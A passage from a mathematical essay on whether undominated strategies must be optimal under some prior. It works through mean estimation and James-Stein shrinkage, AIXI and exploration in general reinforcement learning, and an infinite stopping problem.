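Valdes also asked whether the conjecture might hold for narrower classes of games. In one such class, every run eventually reaches a point after which no action can change the outcome, though no single limit on when this happens applies to all runs. Valdes places the number game in this class, which is correct if never stopping is not an available strategy. If it is available, the outcome is never settled when h is the number that never stopping counts as, because a player who has counted past h will win by stopping and lose by continuing forever. It can be settled only by making never stopping win in that state as well, and then never stopping dominates passing.

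Valdes says that the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for single-turn games. Valdes leaves the question open for games with a fixed maximum number of turns, but suggests that they might reduce to the single-turn case.

Suppose the game has a single turn, in which the player either passes or writes down any whole number. The table is the same as before, so passing is still undominated and never optimal. The original game uses many turns only to give a player with two actions per turn infinitely many strategies. The conjecture is therefore false even for single-turn games if the player can have infinitely many options.

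Suppose instead that a game has a fixed maximum length, with finitely many actions and finitely many possible signals on each turn. Then there are finitely many strategies. If there are also finitely many outcomes, we can sort the hidden states into finitely many groups, so that any given strategy has the same outcome in every state of a group. With five strategies and three outcomes, for example, there are at most 3^5 = 243 groups. We can treat each group as one state, which makes the problem finite. When the agent can rank all the outcomes, the result derived from Börgers's approach in the last section applies and the conjecture is true.

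But Valdes's model allows gaps in the ranking, and with gaps the conjecture fails even in a small single-turn game. Suppose the prizes are three grades of wine and three grades of cheese. The agent prefers better wine to worse and better cheese to worse, but cannot rank any wine against any cheese. There are two states and five options.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | middling wine | middling cheese |
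| B | best cheese | middling cheese |
| C | middling wine | best wine |
| D | worst wine | best cheese |
| E | best wine | worst cheese |

None of the others dominates A. B and C each replace one of A's prizes with something the agent cannot compare with it, while D and E are each worse than A in one state. But A is not optimal under any prior and utilities that respect the agent's ranking. For A to be optimal, both states must have positive probability, since otherwise D or E would be better. Middling wine must also be worth at least as much as the best cheese, or B would be better, and middling cheese must be worth at least as much as the best wine, or C would be better. These last two conditions cannot both hold, because the best wine is worth more than middling wine and the best cheese is worth more than middling cheese.

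## Estimating an unknown mean

In Valdes's number game, passing becomes dominated once the utilities are fixed and the player may randomise. The usual way of estimating an unknown mean is a stronger counterexample because it stays undominated under both conditions, even though it is not optimal under any prior.

An agent wants to estimate a number θ, which could be any real number. It makes one measurement, x, whose error is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It then names an estimate d and suffers a loss of (d − θ)². The states are the possible values of θ, and a strategy is a rule that assigns an estimate to each possible x. Since the agent knows the error distribution, we can value a strategy in each state by its expected loss. The simplest strategy is to report x itself, and its expected loss is the variance of the error, which is 1 in every state.

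Randomising doesn't help here. Duanmu and Roy prove that when the loss is convex, as squared error is, an agent can replace a random estimate with its average without raising the expected loss in any state.

Now suppose the agent has a prior under which θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 9. Its best estimate is then 0.9x, which pulls every measurement a tenth of the way towards 0. The variance of this estimate is 0.81 and it is off by 0.1θ on average, so its expected loss in state θ is

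0.81 + 0.01θ².

The expected loss of 0.9x is below 1 when |θ| < √19 ≈ 4.36, but it is 1.81 at θ = 10. Neither rule dominates the other, but under this prior the average loss is 0.9 for 0.9x and 1 for x. In general, if the prior has variance k², the best estimate is x · k²/(k² + 1), and its average loss is also k²/(k² + 1).

### Why no prior makes it optimal

Under squared error, the best estimate for any prior is the average of θ given x. Suppose reporting x were best under some prior, so that the average of θ given x is x. The measurement is also unbiased, which means that the average of x given θ is θ. The first fact implies E[θx] = E[x²], and the second implies E[θx] = E[θ²]. The expected loss of reporting x is then

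E[(x − θ)²] = E[x²] − 2E[θx] + E[θ²] = 0.

But the expected loss is 1, so no such prior exists. The argument requires E[θ²] to be finite under the prior, since otherwise it subtracts infinity from infinity.

A direct comparison removes that condition. Take a rival rule that reports x − e when x is positive, for some small e, and reports x otherwise. In state θ the rival's expected loss is lower than 1 by

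2e × φ(θ) − e² × Φ(θ),

where φ(θ) is the height of the standard bell curve at θ and Φ(θ) is the probability that x is positive. Let m be the average of φ(θ) under the agent's prior. Since Φ(θ) is at most 1, the rival gains at least e(2m − e) on average, which is positive for any e below 2m. Every prior makes m positive, so under every prior some rival is better than reporting x. With the prior of variance 9, m is about 0.126, and any e up to 0.25 will do.

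No single e works for all priors. At θ = 4 the curve is so low that an alternative with e = 0.2 loses about 0.04. As in the number game, there is a better alternative for each prior, but which one depends on the prior.

### Why nothing dominates it

The standard proof that reporting x is undominated uses a method from *On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility* (Blyth, 1951). Suppose some rival dominates reporting x. Then the rival's expected loss is never above 1 and is below 1 at some θ. Expected losses in this problem vary continuously with θ, so the rival must beat reporting x by at least some fixed amount over an interval of states.

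Under a normal prior with a large standard deviation k, the lowest possible average loss is k²/(k² + 1). Reporting x has an average loss of 1, so no rule can improve on it by more than 1/(k² + 1). The rival's improvement is at least its gain on the interval multiplied by the interval's prior probability, which falls only in proportion to 1/k. For large enough k, this improvement would exceed 1/(k² + 1), which is impossible because the rival would then beat the best possible rule.

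For example, suppose the rival's expected loss is at most 0.99 whenever θ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Under a prior with k = 1,000, that interval has a probability of about 0.0004, so the rival improves on reporting x by about 0.000004 or more. But no rule can improve on reporting x by more than 0.000001 under that prior, so the rival cannot exist. If the gain were smaller or the interval shorter, the same argument would work with a larger k.

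The same calculation shows that reporting x only narrowly fails to be a Bayes strategy. An agent whose prior has a standard deviation of 1,000 multiplies x by 0.999999, so an observer could hardly distinguish it from an agent that reports x. The example refutes the claim that every undominated strategy is a Bayes strategy, but not the weaker claim that every undominated strategy is close to optimal under some prior.

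It also refutes only the statistical version of the claim, in which the agent knows the distribution of the errors. In Valdes's model the hidden state would include the error, so a prior that put probability 1 on an error of 0 would make reporting x optimal.

Undominated strategies can be much less sensible than this one. Duanmu and Roy give an example that amounts to estimating a coin's probability of heads, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, from a single toss. The rule that always answers 0 is undominated because any other rule does worse when the probability of heads is small enough. But it isn't optimal under any prior, because the average probability of heads given the toss is always greater than 0. It answers 0 even after the coin has landed heads, when 0 is impossible. Duanmu and Roy label the states so that they form a compact set, but the expected loss then jumps at one state,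 so their theorem for compact sets and continuous losses doesn't apply.

### Three or more means

The converse, that every Bayes strategy is undominated, also fails in this problem if we count "flat" priors. A flat prior has the same density at every real number. Its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call it improper (a prior whose total is 1 is proper). If we apply the usual updating formula to the flat prior anyway, we get a normal distribution centred on x after seeing x, so the best estimate is x.

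Suppose the agent has p unknown means instead of one, with a separate measurement of each, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Reporting every measurement unchanged has an expected loss of p and is still optimal under the flat prior. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that this rule is undominated when p is 1 or 2 but dominated when p is 3 or more.

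James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit rule that dominates it. If |x|² is the sum of the squared measurements, the rule multiplies every measurement by

1 − (p − 2)/|x|².

For three measurements of 2, 1 and 2, |x|² is 9 and the factor is 8/9, so the estimates are about 1.78, 0.89 and 1.78. The expected loss of the rule is

p − (p − 2)² × E[1/(p − 2 + 2K)],

where K is a random whole number with a Poisson distribution whose mean is half the sum of the squared true values. The expression is below p in every state. If all the true values are 0, K is always 0 and the formula reduces to p − (p − 2) = 2. The rule's expected loss at that point is therefore 2 for any p from three up, while reporting the measurements costs 3 with three means and 100 with a hundred.

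With ten means, the expected losses are as follows.

| Rule | Every true value 0 | Every true value 1 | Every true value 3 | Every true value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the measurements | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| James–Stein | 2 | 6.21 | 9.33 | 9.75 |
| Multiply by 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 10.6 |

The result surprised statisticians because the quantities need not be related. Stein's informal explanation is that measurement error makes the vector of measurements longer than the vector of true values. On average, |x|² exceeds the sum of the squared true values by p. When p is large, the excess is nearly certain, so it is reasonable to shrink the estimates. Shrinking them towards any other point chosen in advance would also give a rule that dominates reporting the measurements.

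Shrinkage lowers the total expected loss but can make a single estimate much worse. Stein considers a case where one true value is large and the rest are 0. If there are a hundred means and the large one is 10, good shrinkage roughly halves every measurement. The total expected loss falls from 100 to about 50, but about half of the remaining loss comes from the large value, whose expected loss rises from 1 to about 25. This is consistent with the result for one mean, where no rule can beat reporting x in every state.

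The result therefore depends on whether the agent is willing to trade errors in one quantity against errors in another. *Larry Brown's Work on Admissibility* (Johnstone, 2019) describes a theorem of Brown's about an agent that has not settled how much each error matters. If another estimator must do at least as well under every possible set of weights on the errors, reporting the measurements is undominated for any number of means. If the agent can limit how unequal the weights are, reporting the measurements is again dominated when there are enough means.

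Some of James and Stein's contemporaries suspected that the effect came from using an unbounded loss. James and Stein replied with a similar result for losses that rise more and more slowly as the squared error grows, some of which are bounded. They also stated a version for non-normal errors with finite fourth moments.

### Why three means differ from one

Blyth's method shows why the number of means matters. With p means and normal priors of standard deviation k, the most that any rule can gain on average over reporting the measurements is p/(k² + 1). The region where a rival rule does better is a ball in p dimensions, and its probability falls in proportion to 1/kᵖ. With one mean, this probability falls more slowly than the maximum gain, so for large k the rival would have to gain more than is possible, but with three or more means it falls faster, so this contradiction does not arise.

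With two means, the ball's probability and the possible gain both fall in proportion to 1/k², so normal priors don't prove the result. Duanmu and Roy say that their version of the argument with normal priors covers this case too, but it requires the ball's probability to be much larger than the possible gain. Stein did prove the result, using a lower bound on the expected loss, and James and Stein found a different series of priors for which Blyth's method works.

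Brown later connected the problem to Brownian motion. In one or two dimensions, a particle in Brownian motion is certain to keep returning near its starting point, but in three or more it may drift away for good. As Johnstone explains, each estimate derived from a prior, proper or not, corresponds to a modified Brownian motion. If the estimate is undominated, the particle always returns. The converse holds if the estimate never differs from the measurements by more than some fixed amount.

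### Proper priors are safe

None of this affects an agent with a proper prior. Under squared error, such an agent has only one best strategy, so no other strategy can dominate it. With ten means and a normal prior of variance 9 for each, the best strategy is to multiply each measurement by 0.9, which has an average loss of 9.0. The James–Stein rule averages 9.2, and reporting the measurements unchanged averages 10. The table also shows that the James–Stein rule does not dominate multiplying by 0.9, since it does worse when every true value is 3.

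The proof fails for the flat prior because the total expected losses are all infinite. Suppose ten measurements have squares that add up to 20. An agent with the flat prior expects a loss of 10 from reporting the measurements themselves and 13.2 from reporting the James–Stein estimate. It would also prefer reporting the measurements after seeing any other set. Yet before the measurements come in, the James–Stein rule has the lower expected loss whatever the true values are. With a proper prior and finite expected losses, averaging over measurements and averaging over states must give the same total, so the two comparisons cannot conflict in this way.

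Proper priors also protect an agent that faces several problems at once. Reporting x is undominated for one mean, but reporting it in three such problems together is dominated. Johnstone calls an estimate immune if combining it with any undominated estimate for an independent problem always gives an undominated pair. Brown proved that every estimate from a proper prior is immune, and Johnstone and Lalley proved in 1984 that no others are. So for this problem, an agent has a reason to use a proper prior if it wants its separate choices to remain undominated when taken together. The one-mean problem alone doesn't provide this reason.

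### Four ways to restore the link

Statisticians have widened the notion of a Bayes strategy so that it includes reporting x. Each extension loses something.

The simplest extension adds limits of Bayes strategies. As k grows, the factor k²/(k² + 1) approaches 1, so reporting x is one such limit. Duanmu and Roy quote a general theorem in a form due to Brown. It assumes that every observation has positive density in every state and that the possible estimates form a closed convex set. The loss must be strictly convex in the estimate, not jump upwards at a limit, and grow without bound as the estimate does. Every undominated strategy is then the limit, for almost every observation, of Bayes strategies whose priors each involve finitely many states. The converse is false, since reporting three or more measurements is also such a limit but is dominated.

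*Universal priors* (2026) applies this theorem to a method that fits a prior to the data and then estimates from that prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) states the limit theorem under compactness conditions and treats it as equivalent to the claim that the Bayes strategies are essentially complete. Without compactness, this equivalence can fail. For example, reporting x is a limit of Bayes strategies, but no Bayes strategy does at least as well as reporting x in every state.

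Another extension allows improper priors, so the weights on the states may have an infinite total. A strategy is generalised Bayes if, after each observation, it minimises the expected loss calculated from such weights. Duanmu and Roy quote a theorem of Berger and Srinivasan for exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions. Under this theorem, every undominated strategy is generalised Bayes if the loss is jointly continuous, strictly convex in the estimate, and grows without bound as the estimate does.

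The converse fails here too, even with only one mean. If the prior density at θ is e^θ, so that larger values always get more weight, the best estimate after seeing x is x + 1. Its expected loss is 2 in every state, while that of reporting x is 1, so reporting x dominates it. Johnstone summarises the later research as showing that priors which are too diffuse produce dominated estimates, and that the most useful improper priors lie close to the boundary.

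A finitely additive prior can spread a total probability of 1 evenly over the whole line while giving every bounded interval probability zero. A strategy is extended admissible if no rival beats it by some fixed margin in every state. As Duanmu and Roy state it, the main theorem of Heath and Sudderth (1978) is that every strategy that is Bayes under a finitely additive prior is extended admissible, and that the converse holds if the loss is bounded and the set of strategies is convex.

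The second half of the theorem doesn't cover the original problem, because squared error is unbounded. Extended admissibility is also weaker than being undominated, and some strategies that are Bayes under a finitely additive prior are dominated. Finitely additive priors are also harder to work with. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (2026) notes that the monotone and dominated convergence theorems, the usual tools for exchanging limits and expectations, can fail for them.

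Duanmu and colleagues characterise undominated strategies using finitely additive priors. They assume that each strategy's expected loss is bounded across states, that the set of strategies is compact, and that expected loss varies continuously with the strategy. A strategy is then undominated exactly when, for each state and each margin e, some finitely additive prior gives that state a positive probability q and the strategy's expected loss under that prior is within qe of the lowest achievable. Their introduction describes this as being Bayes under a finitely additive prior, but the theorem is weaker, since the prior may change with the state and the margin, and the strategy need not be exactly optimal.

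The last extension uses infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. With a normal prior whose standard deviation K is infinitely large, the average loss from reporting x exceeds the minimum by 1/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal. Duanmu and Roy prove that a strategy with finite expected losses is extended admissible among finite mixtures of non-randomised strategies exactly when some prior that allows infinite and infinitesimal values puts its expected loss within an infinitesimal of the best among those mixtures. Their result doesn't require compactness or a bounded loss. But this test does not exclude every dominated strategy, since reporting three or more measurements also passes it.

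Duanmu and colleagues close that gap by proving that, if the set of strategies is convex, a strategy is undominated exactly when it is optimal under a prior that gives every ordinary state a positive weight, which may be infinitesimal. This restores the link in both directions with almost no conditions on the problem. However, the strategy only has to be the best of the ordinary strategies, which exclude rules such as multiplying x by K²/(K² + 1) that exist only in the larger number system. The proof also shows that a suitable prior exists without constructing it, so an agent can't use it to find that prior.

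Duanmu and colleagues apply the method to the Graybill–Deal estimate, which combines two samples with the same unknown mean by giving more weight to the sample that varies less. They prove that no estimate in a certain class of unbiased estimates dominates it, which answers a question other statisticians raised in 1982.

### Sampling without a fixed limit

So far the agent has made a fixed number of measurements. In Blyth's original paper, the agent also chooses how many measurements to make and counts their number as a loss. Blyth proved that, with a few exceptions, the resulting estimates of a normal mean are undominated among procedures whose expected loss is continuous in the state.

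When the agent can stop early, the flat prior can lead to a dominated estimate even with a single mean. Johnstone reports an example of Brown's in which the agent watches a randomly moving quantity and estimates its average rate of change. Under the flat prior, the optimal estimate is the distance moved divided by the time elapsed, whatever the stopping rule, because updating depends on what the agent has seen and not on its rule for stopping. This estimate is undominated if the agent always stops at the same time, but dominated if the agent stops as soon as the evidence strongly favours one of two hypotheses, or at a fixed deadline if that comes first.

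For testing hypotheses, proper priors can be enough even when sampling has no fixed limit. In *Complete Classes for Sequential Tests of Hypotheses*, Brown, Cohen and Strawderman (1980) studied tests whose loss is the cost of the observations plus the cost of a wrong final decision. They reported that if the closure of the set of states in the null hypothesis is compact and the first observation has a positive cost, the Bayes tests form a complete class, so every other test is dominated by some Bayes test.

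Brown, Cohen and Strawderman later published a *Correction* withdrawing two of the paper's theorems as originally stated. The corrected version of one, about a complete class, applies only to one-sided tests in one-dimensional exponential families.

In *Properties of Bayes Sequential Tests*, Berk, Brown and Cohen (1981) studied tests between two hypotheses that share a compact boundary, using independent observations. The loss combines the probability of a wrong decision with the expected number of observations. They proved that the probability that a Bayes test is still running after n observations falls at least exponentially in n. They also showed that the test's expected loss varies continuously with the state, and used this to prove further complete class theorems. A Bayes test here has no fixed maximum length, but very long runs are so unlikely that the problem behaves much like a bounded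 one.

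## An agent that must learn in any computable environment

An agent in general reinforcement learning knows much less than the agent in the estimation problems, which knew how its measurements depended on the unknown mean. At each of infinitely many steps, the reinforcement learning agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of earlier steps. The agent does not know its environment, which could be any computable one, meaning any that a computer program could simulate.

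Here the states are environments, and strategies are called policies. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. They also discount later rewards, which keeps the total finite. For example, if the reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total discounted reward. Under these assumptions, every prior has at least one best policy.

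Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as the ideal agent for this problem. AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under a fixed prior that gives every environment some weight and favours simple ones. In the usual version, an environment whose shortest program is K bits long has weight 2⁻ᴷ, so a 10-bit environment has weight 1/1,024. No computer can run AIXI exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but notes a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

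### Every policy is undominated

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is undominated, or "Pareto optimal". This is expected, since its prior gives weight to every environment. But Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

If a policy Q does better than a policy P in at least one environment, the two must act differently after some history, at a point where later rewards still count. We can then construct an environment that repeats the observations and rewards of the earliest such history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes P's next action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. P has the higher value there, so Q does not dominate it. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment", and one exists for every P and every such Q.

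For example, let P be the policy of always going left. A rival policy goes left three times and then turns right if all three rewards were 0. The buddy environment gives reward 0 for three steps, then 1 forever if the fourth move is left and 0 forever if it is right. With the discount above, P has value 1/16 + 1/32 + ... = 1/8 and the rival has value 0.

The theorem assumes only that rewards of 0 and 1 are possible and that the class of environments includes the buddies. P need not be computable, because a buddy's program only stores one finite history and one action. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the result to randomised policies, for which the buddy rewards an action that P is more likely to take than the rival is. The buddies need only finitely many internal states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes than the class of computable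 environments.

Every policy is undominated because, after any history, some environment rewards any given action. Endless time is not essential either, since every strategy in Valdes's finite die game was also undominated. Dominance can rule out policies if the class excludes such environments. Suppose the agent knows that it faces two levers, each of which pays a fixed but unknown amount. A policy that tries both and then keeps pulling the better one dominates a policy that tries both and then keeps pulling the worse one. If any computable environment is possible, the policy that keeps pulling the worse lever is undominated, because the payoffs might reverse at the third pull.

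### Which priors favour always going left

Suppose an agent's prior gives a weight of 0.9 to the environment in which going right always gives a reward of 1 and going left always gives 0. Always going left then has an expected value of at most 0.1, while always going right has an expected value of at least 0.9. A maximiser with this prior would not always go left, even though no policy dominates that one. An agent that merely avoids dominated policies therefore has no reason to choose the maximiser's policy over always going left.

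Always going left is optimal under some other prior, for example if the agent is certain that left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. If the agent is certain that every reward will be 0, all policies are optimal. So the undominated policies here are exactly the Bayes strategies, but this doesn't rule out any policy.

Each of these priors puts all its weight on one environment. Universal priors give every environment in the class some weight, and a suitable one is harder to find. Leike and Hutter prove that if the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, each policy is the only optimal one under some universal prior. They also construct a single universal prior under which all policies tie, by scrambling the agent's actions at random so that its choices make no difference.

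If there is no last step, always going left is not optimal under any universal prior. Let N be an environment that gives a reward of 0 at each step until the agent first goes right, and 1 at every step from then on. Suppose N has a prior weight of 0.01 and the agent has gone left many times without reward. This history is consistent with N, so N's weight is still at least 0.01. Going right is therefore worth at least 1% of the largest total reward still available. Continuing left is worth something only if it eventually brings a reward. Under a countably additive prior, the probability that it will do so shrinks towards zero as the unrewarded steps accumulate. Once this probability falls below 0.01, going right is better.

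The argument works for any computable deterministic policy, using an environment that gives a reward of 0 until the agent departs from the policy and 1 for ever afterwards. Leike and Hutter reach the same conclusion from the fact that AIXI is not computable. In problems with finitely many strategies, an undominated strategy is always optimal under some prior that rules nothing out. But here, the policy of always going left is undominated, yet optimal only under a prior that rules out some computable environment.

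The difference in value is small, however. For any computable policy and any margin, Leike and Hutter find a universal prior whose maximiser comes within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Even a policy of doing nothing is therefore nearly optimal under some universal prior. The maximiser can come this close because later rewards are discounted. If each reward counts for half as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step is worth less than 0.001, so the maximiser only has to copy the policy for ten steps.

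### Priors that prevent exploration

These results depend on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They start with a universal prior and a computable policy, such as always going left. They then add an environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The dogmatic prior gives this environment, say, 100 times the weight of the original mixture of environments.

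As long as the agent follows the policy, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. The agent remains about 99% sure that departing from the policy would lose it all future reward. The expected reward from departing is therefore at most 1/101 of the largest total still available. If the policy's expected reward under the original prior is more than 0.01 of that total, following it is the only optimal action.

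This condition matters because in environment N the expected reward from going left eventually falls below the threshold, and then even a dogmatic agent may try going right. But the agent can stick indefinitely to a policy that earns a modest reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and earns 1 for each correct answer. A dogmatic prior can make it keep following a policy that gets every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half of them right. In a problem with several levers, such a prior can make the agent keep pulling any lever whose expected reward is not zero.

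Such priors are hard to rule out as artificial. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length, so one might try to exclude dogmatic languages by requiring that short programs can translate between the proposed language and an ordinary one. But dogmatic languages can pass this test. For a threshold of 0.001, a dogmatic language needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating the other way takes little more than a description of the ordinary language, the policy and the threshold, which is short if the policy is simple. Leike and Hutter add that any such test only moves the problem to the choice of the ordinary language.

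### Learning in the long run

Another standard for judging policies, which doesn't depend on a prior, is whether the agent eventually does as well as possible in whichever environment it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) defines the strongest version as requiring the agent to eventually perform optimally from its current position. An agent can meet this requirement even after early mistakes that it cannot undo.

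*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that some researchers conjectured that AIXI would meet this standard. Orseau showed in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can remain suboptimal, and extended the result to any fixed prior. Leike's thesis gives a short proof using an environment with two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring at step t starts a run of zero rewards that lasts until only a fraction 1/t of the remaining discounted value is left. With the halving discount, a run that starts at step 1,000 lasts ten steps.

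Suppose a maximiser explored infinitely often in this environment. A Bayesian agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, so it would expect almost nothing whenever it explored at a late enough step. But the true environment keeps at least its prior weight w, and the safe action is worth 1/2 there, so the agent can always expect at least w/2 from the safe action. A maximiser would not explore when it expected less than that, so it explores only finitely often.

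A second environment is identical until some time after the agent has stopped exploring, but from then on exploring always gives a reward of 1. The agent never notices the change and keeps receiving 1/2 at each step when it could receive 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent's choice is still correct under its prior, which gives such a change too little probability to justify repeated checks.

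A maximiser does learn to act optimally if the environment has finitely many observable states, the agent can always get from any state to any other, and its discount makes it look further and further ahead as time passes. If it always looks the same distance ahead, a dogmatic prior can still prevent it from learning to act optimally in such an environment.

Without such restrictions, an agent has to keep exploring, and exploring at random helps. Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that no deterministic policy meets the strongest standard in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds that every deterministic policy, including AIXI, fails even if one tolerates any permanent shortfall below 1/4. The paper presents an agent that meets the weaker standard for a chosen tolerance. This agent predicts the return from each action directly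 and usually takes the one with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random.

Thompson sampling is an older way to explore at random. The agent draws one environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero. The proof covers any countable class of environments if the prior gives the true environment some weight.

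The intuition is simplest for deterministic environments. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and learns that the environment was wrong. If the environment predicts too little, the agent may never discover the error by following that environment's best policy, since the policy may yield exactly the predicted rewards. But the agent also sometimes draws an environment close to the true one, and the higher rewards it then receives refute the pessimistic ones.

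Thompson sampling does not meet the strongest standard, because the gap need not tend to zero in every run. Leike and colleagues give an example where a better path may open at any time, so the agent must keep checking for it. With the halving discount, the agent falls short by at least 1/8 infinitely often, although these shortfalls become rarer.

They also proved that the average reward lost per step tends to zero if the environment allows recovery from mistakes and the discount function meets some mild conditions. Without recovery, no policy can guarantee this. In one environment, moving left first might lead to a reward of 1 forever and moving right to 0, while in another the rewards are swapped. Either first move therefore leaves the agent with a reward of 0 forever in one of the two environments.

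Such traps also weaken the long-run standard. Once an agent is caught in one, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as acting optimally. According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), policies that satisfy the standard must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy the agent.

### Best by its own prior

A defender of AIXI can reply that the maximiser still has the highest expected reward under its own prior, and that learning everything in the long run may not be worth the reward lost along the way. Leike and colleagues support this with an example that has 101 levers. The first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the other hundred gives 1, and the rest give nothing. The agent thinks each of the hundred is equally likely to be the one that gives 1. With the halving discount, the maximiser always pulls the first lever, and over the first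 hundred steps it gets 1 less in total reward than an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and gets about 50 less.

If only these hundred environments are possible, pulling the first lever dominates Thompson sampling, which does equally badly in all of them. If every computable environment is possible, neither policy dominates the other, and the maximiser's advantage depends on the prior.

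A different prior can reverse the ranking. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 for ever after the first action AIXI chooses under the original prior, and reward 1 for ever after any other first action. Under a universal prior that gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI's expected value is at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action gets at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of prior.

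The LessWrong post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* accepts these theorems but denies that they count against AIXI. It argues that a prior always encodes some knowledge, so a bad prior naturally leads to bad behaviour, and that refusing to explore is reasonable when the risk seems too high. It also points out that AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own actions, so people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable history to learn from. This is a fair defence of maximising for an agent that already has a prior it trusts. It doesn't help derive maximisation from the avoidance of dominated policies, because this setting has no dominated policies to avoid.

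Leike's thesis supports the point about supplying a history. A Bayesian agent that would not explore enough by itself can still learn to act well if another policy explores for it. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* builds on a similar idea. Its agent normally maximises expected reward under its prior, but at random times, with decreasing frequency, it follows a mentor's policy instead. This can show it good strategies it would have judged too risky to try.

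## Putting off a prize that keeps growing

The agents in the last section discounted later rewards, which ensured that every prior had a best policy. Without discounting, an agent can take the best action at every step and still end up with nothing, even if it faces no uncertainty.

Suppose a prize grows over time. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, ... the agent can stop and collect 1 − 1/(t + 1), or wait for the next step. If the agent never stops, it gets 0. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, credits this problem to the mathematician Ralph Strauch.

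| Stop at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 99 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0 |

Since the agent knows everything relevant, there is only one state, and a strategy dominates any other that yields less. Stopping at step t + 1 therefore dominates stopping at step t, and stopping at any step after 0 dominates never stopping. Randomising doesn't change this, because if a randomised strategy has any chance of stopping, delaying every stop by one step yields more.

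### The value equation

Dynamic programming is a method for solving a problem with many steps by working on one step at a time. It uses the best attainable value from each step, V(t), which is the lowest number that no strategy's payoff from that step can exceed. In this problem, the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by stopping late enough, but never reaches 1, so V(t) = 1 at every step. These values satisfy the equation

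V(t) = max{1 − 1/(t + 1), V(t + 1)}.

The two terms are the value of stopping now and the value of waiting and then acting optimally. Because V(t + 1) = 1, waiting always gives the maximum, and stopping gives 1/(t + 1) less. An agent that follows the equation therefore waits at every step, and its payoff is 0.

The same reasoning works well if there is a deadline. If the agent must stop by step 999, it waits until then and collects 0.999. Later deadlines bring its payoff closer to 1, but with no deadline the payoff drops to 0.

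The equation doesn't determine V by itself, since any constant of 1 or more also satisfies it. An agent that wrongly believed it could always get 5 would find no contradiction, because the larger of 5 and any prize on offer is 5. *Positive Dynamic Programming* (Peerzada, 2024) summarises a 1967 result by the statistician David Blackwell that identifies the right solution. If rewards are never negative and there are countably many actions, the best attainable value is the smallest non-negative solution. We can find it by starting with 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. Here, n rounds give 1 − 1/(t + n), the best payoff for an agent at step t that may wait at most n − 1 more steps. This payoff rises towards 1 as n grows.

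### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

In *How to Gamble If You Must*, which allows probabilities to be only finitely additive, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage identified a condition for optimality that waiting for ever fails to meet. Sudderth's *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (1972) gives a version of this result for countably additive probabilities.

At each step, the agent's total is the rewards it has already collected plus the best value it can still attain. The expected total starts at V(0) and never rises, since no strategy beats the best attainable value. A strategy is thrifty if the expected total never falls either. It is equalizing if the best value still attainable tends to zero in expectation, so that the agent eventually receives what it was waiting for. The theorem is that a strategy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

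The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) prove this for non-negative rewards. The proof amounts to splitting the shortfall of any strategy into two parts:

V(0) − payoff = value lost through bad actions + value never collected.

Neither part can be negative, so the shortfall is zero only if both parts are zero. A strategy is thrifty if the value lost is zero, and it is equalizing if the value never collected is zero.

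| Strategy | Payoff | Value lost | Value never collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stop at step 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at the start, then stop at step 9 or never | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any chance of stopping loses some value, so only waiting for ever is thrifty, and it is not equalizing. No strategy is therefore optimal.

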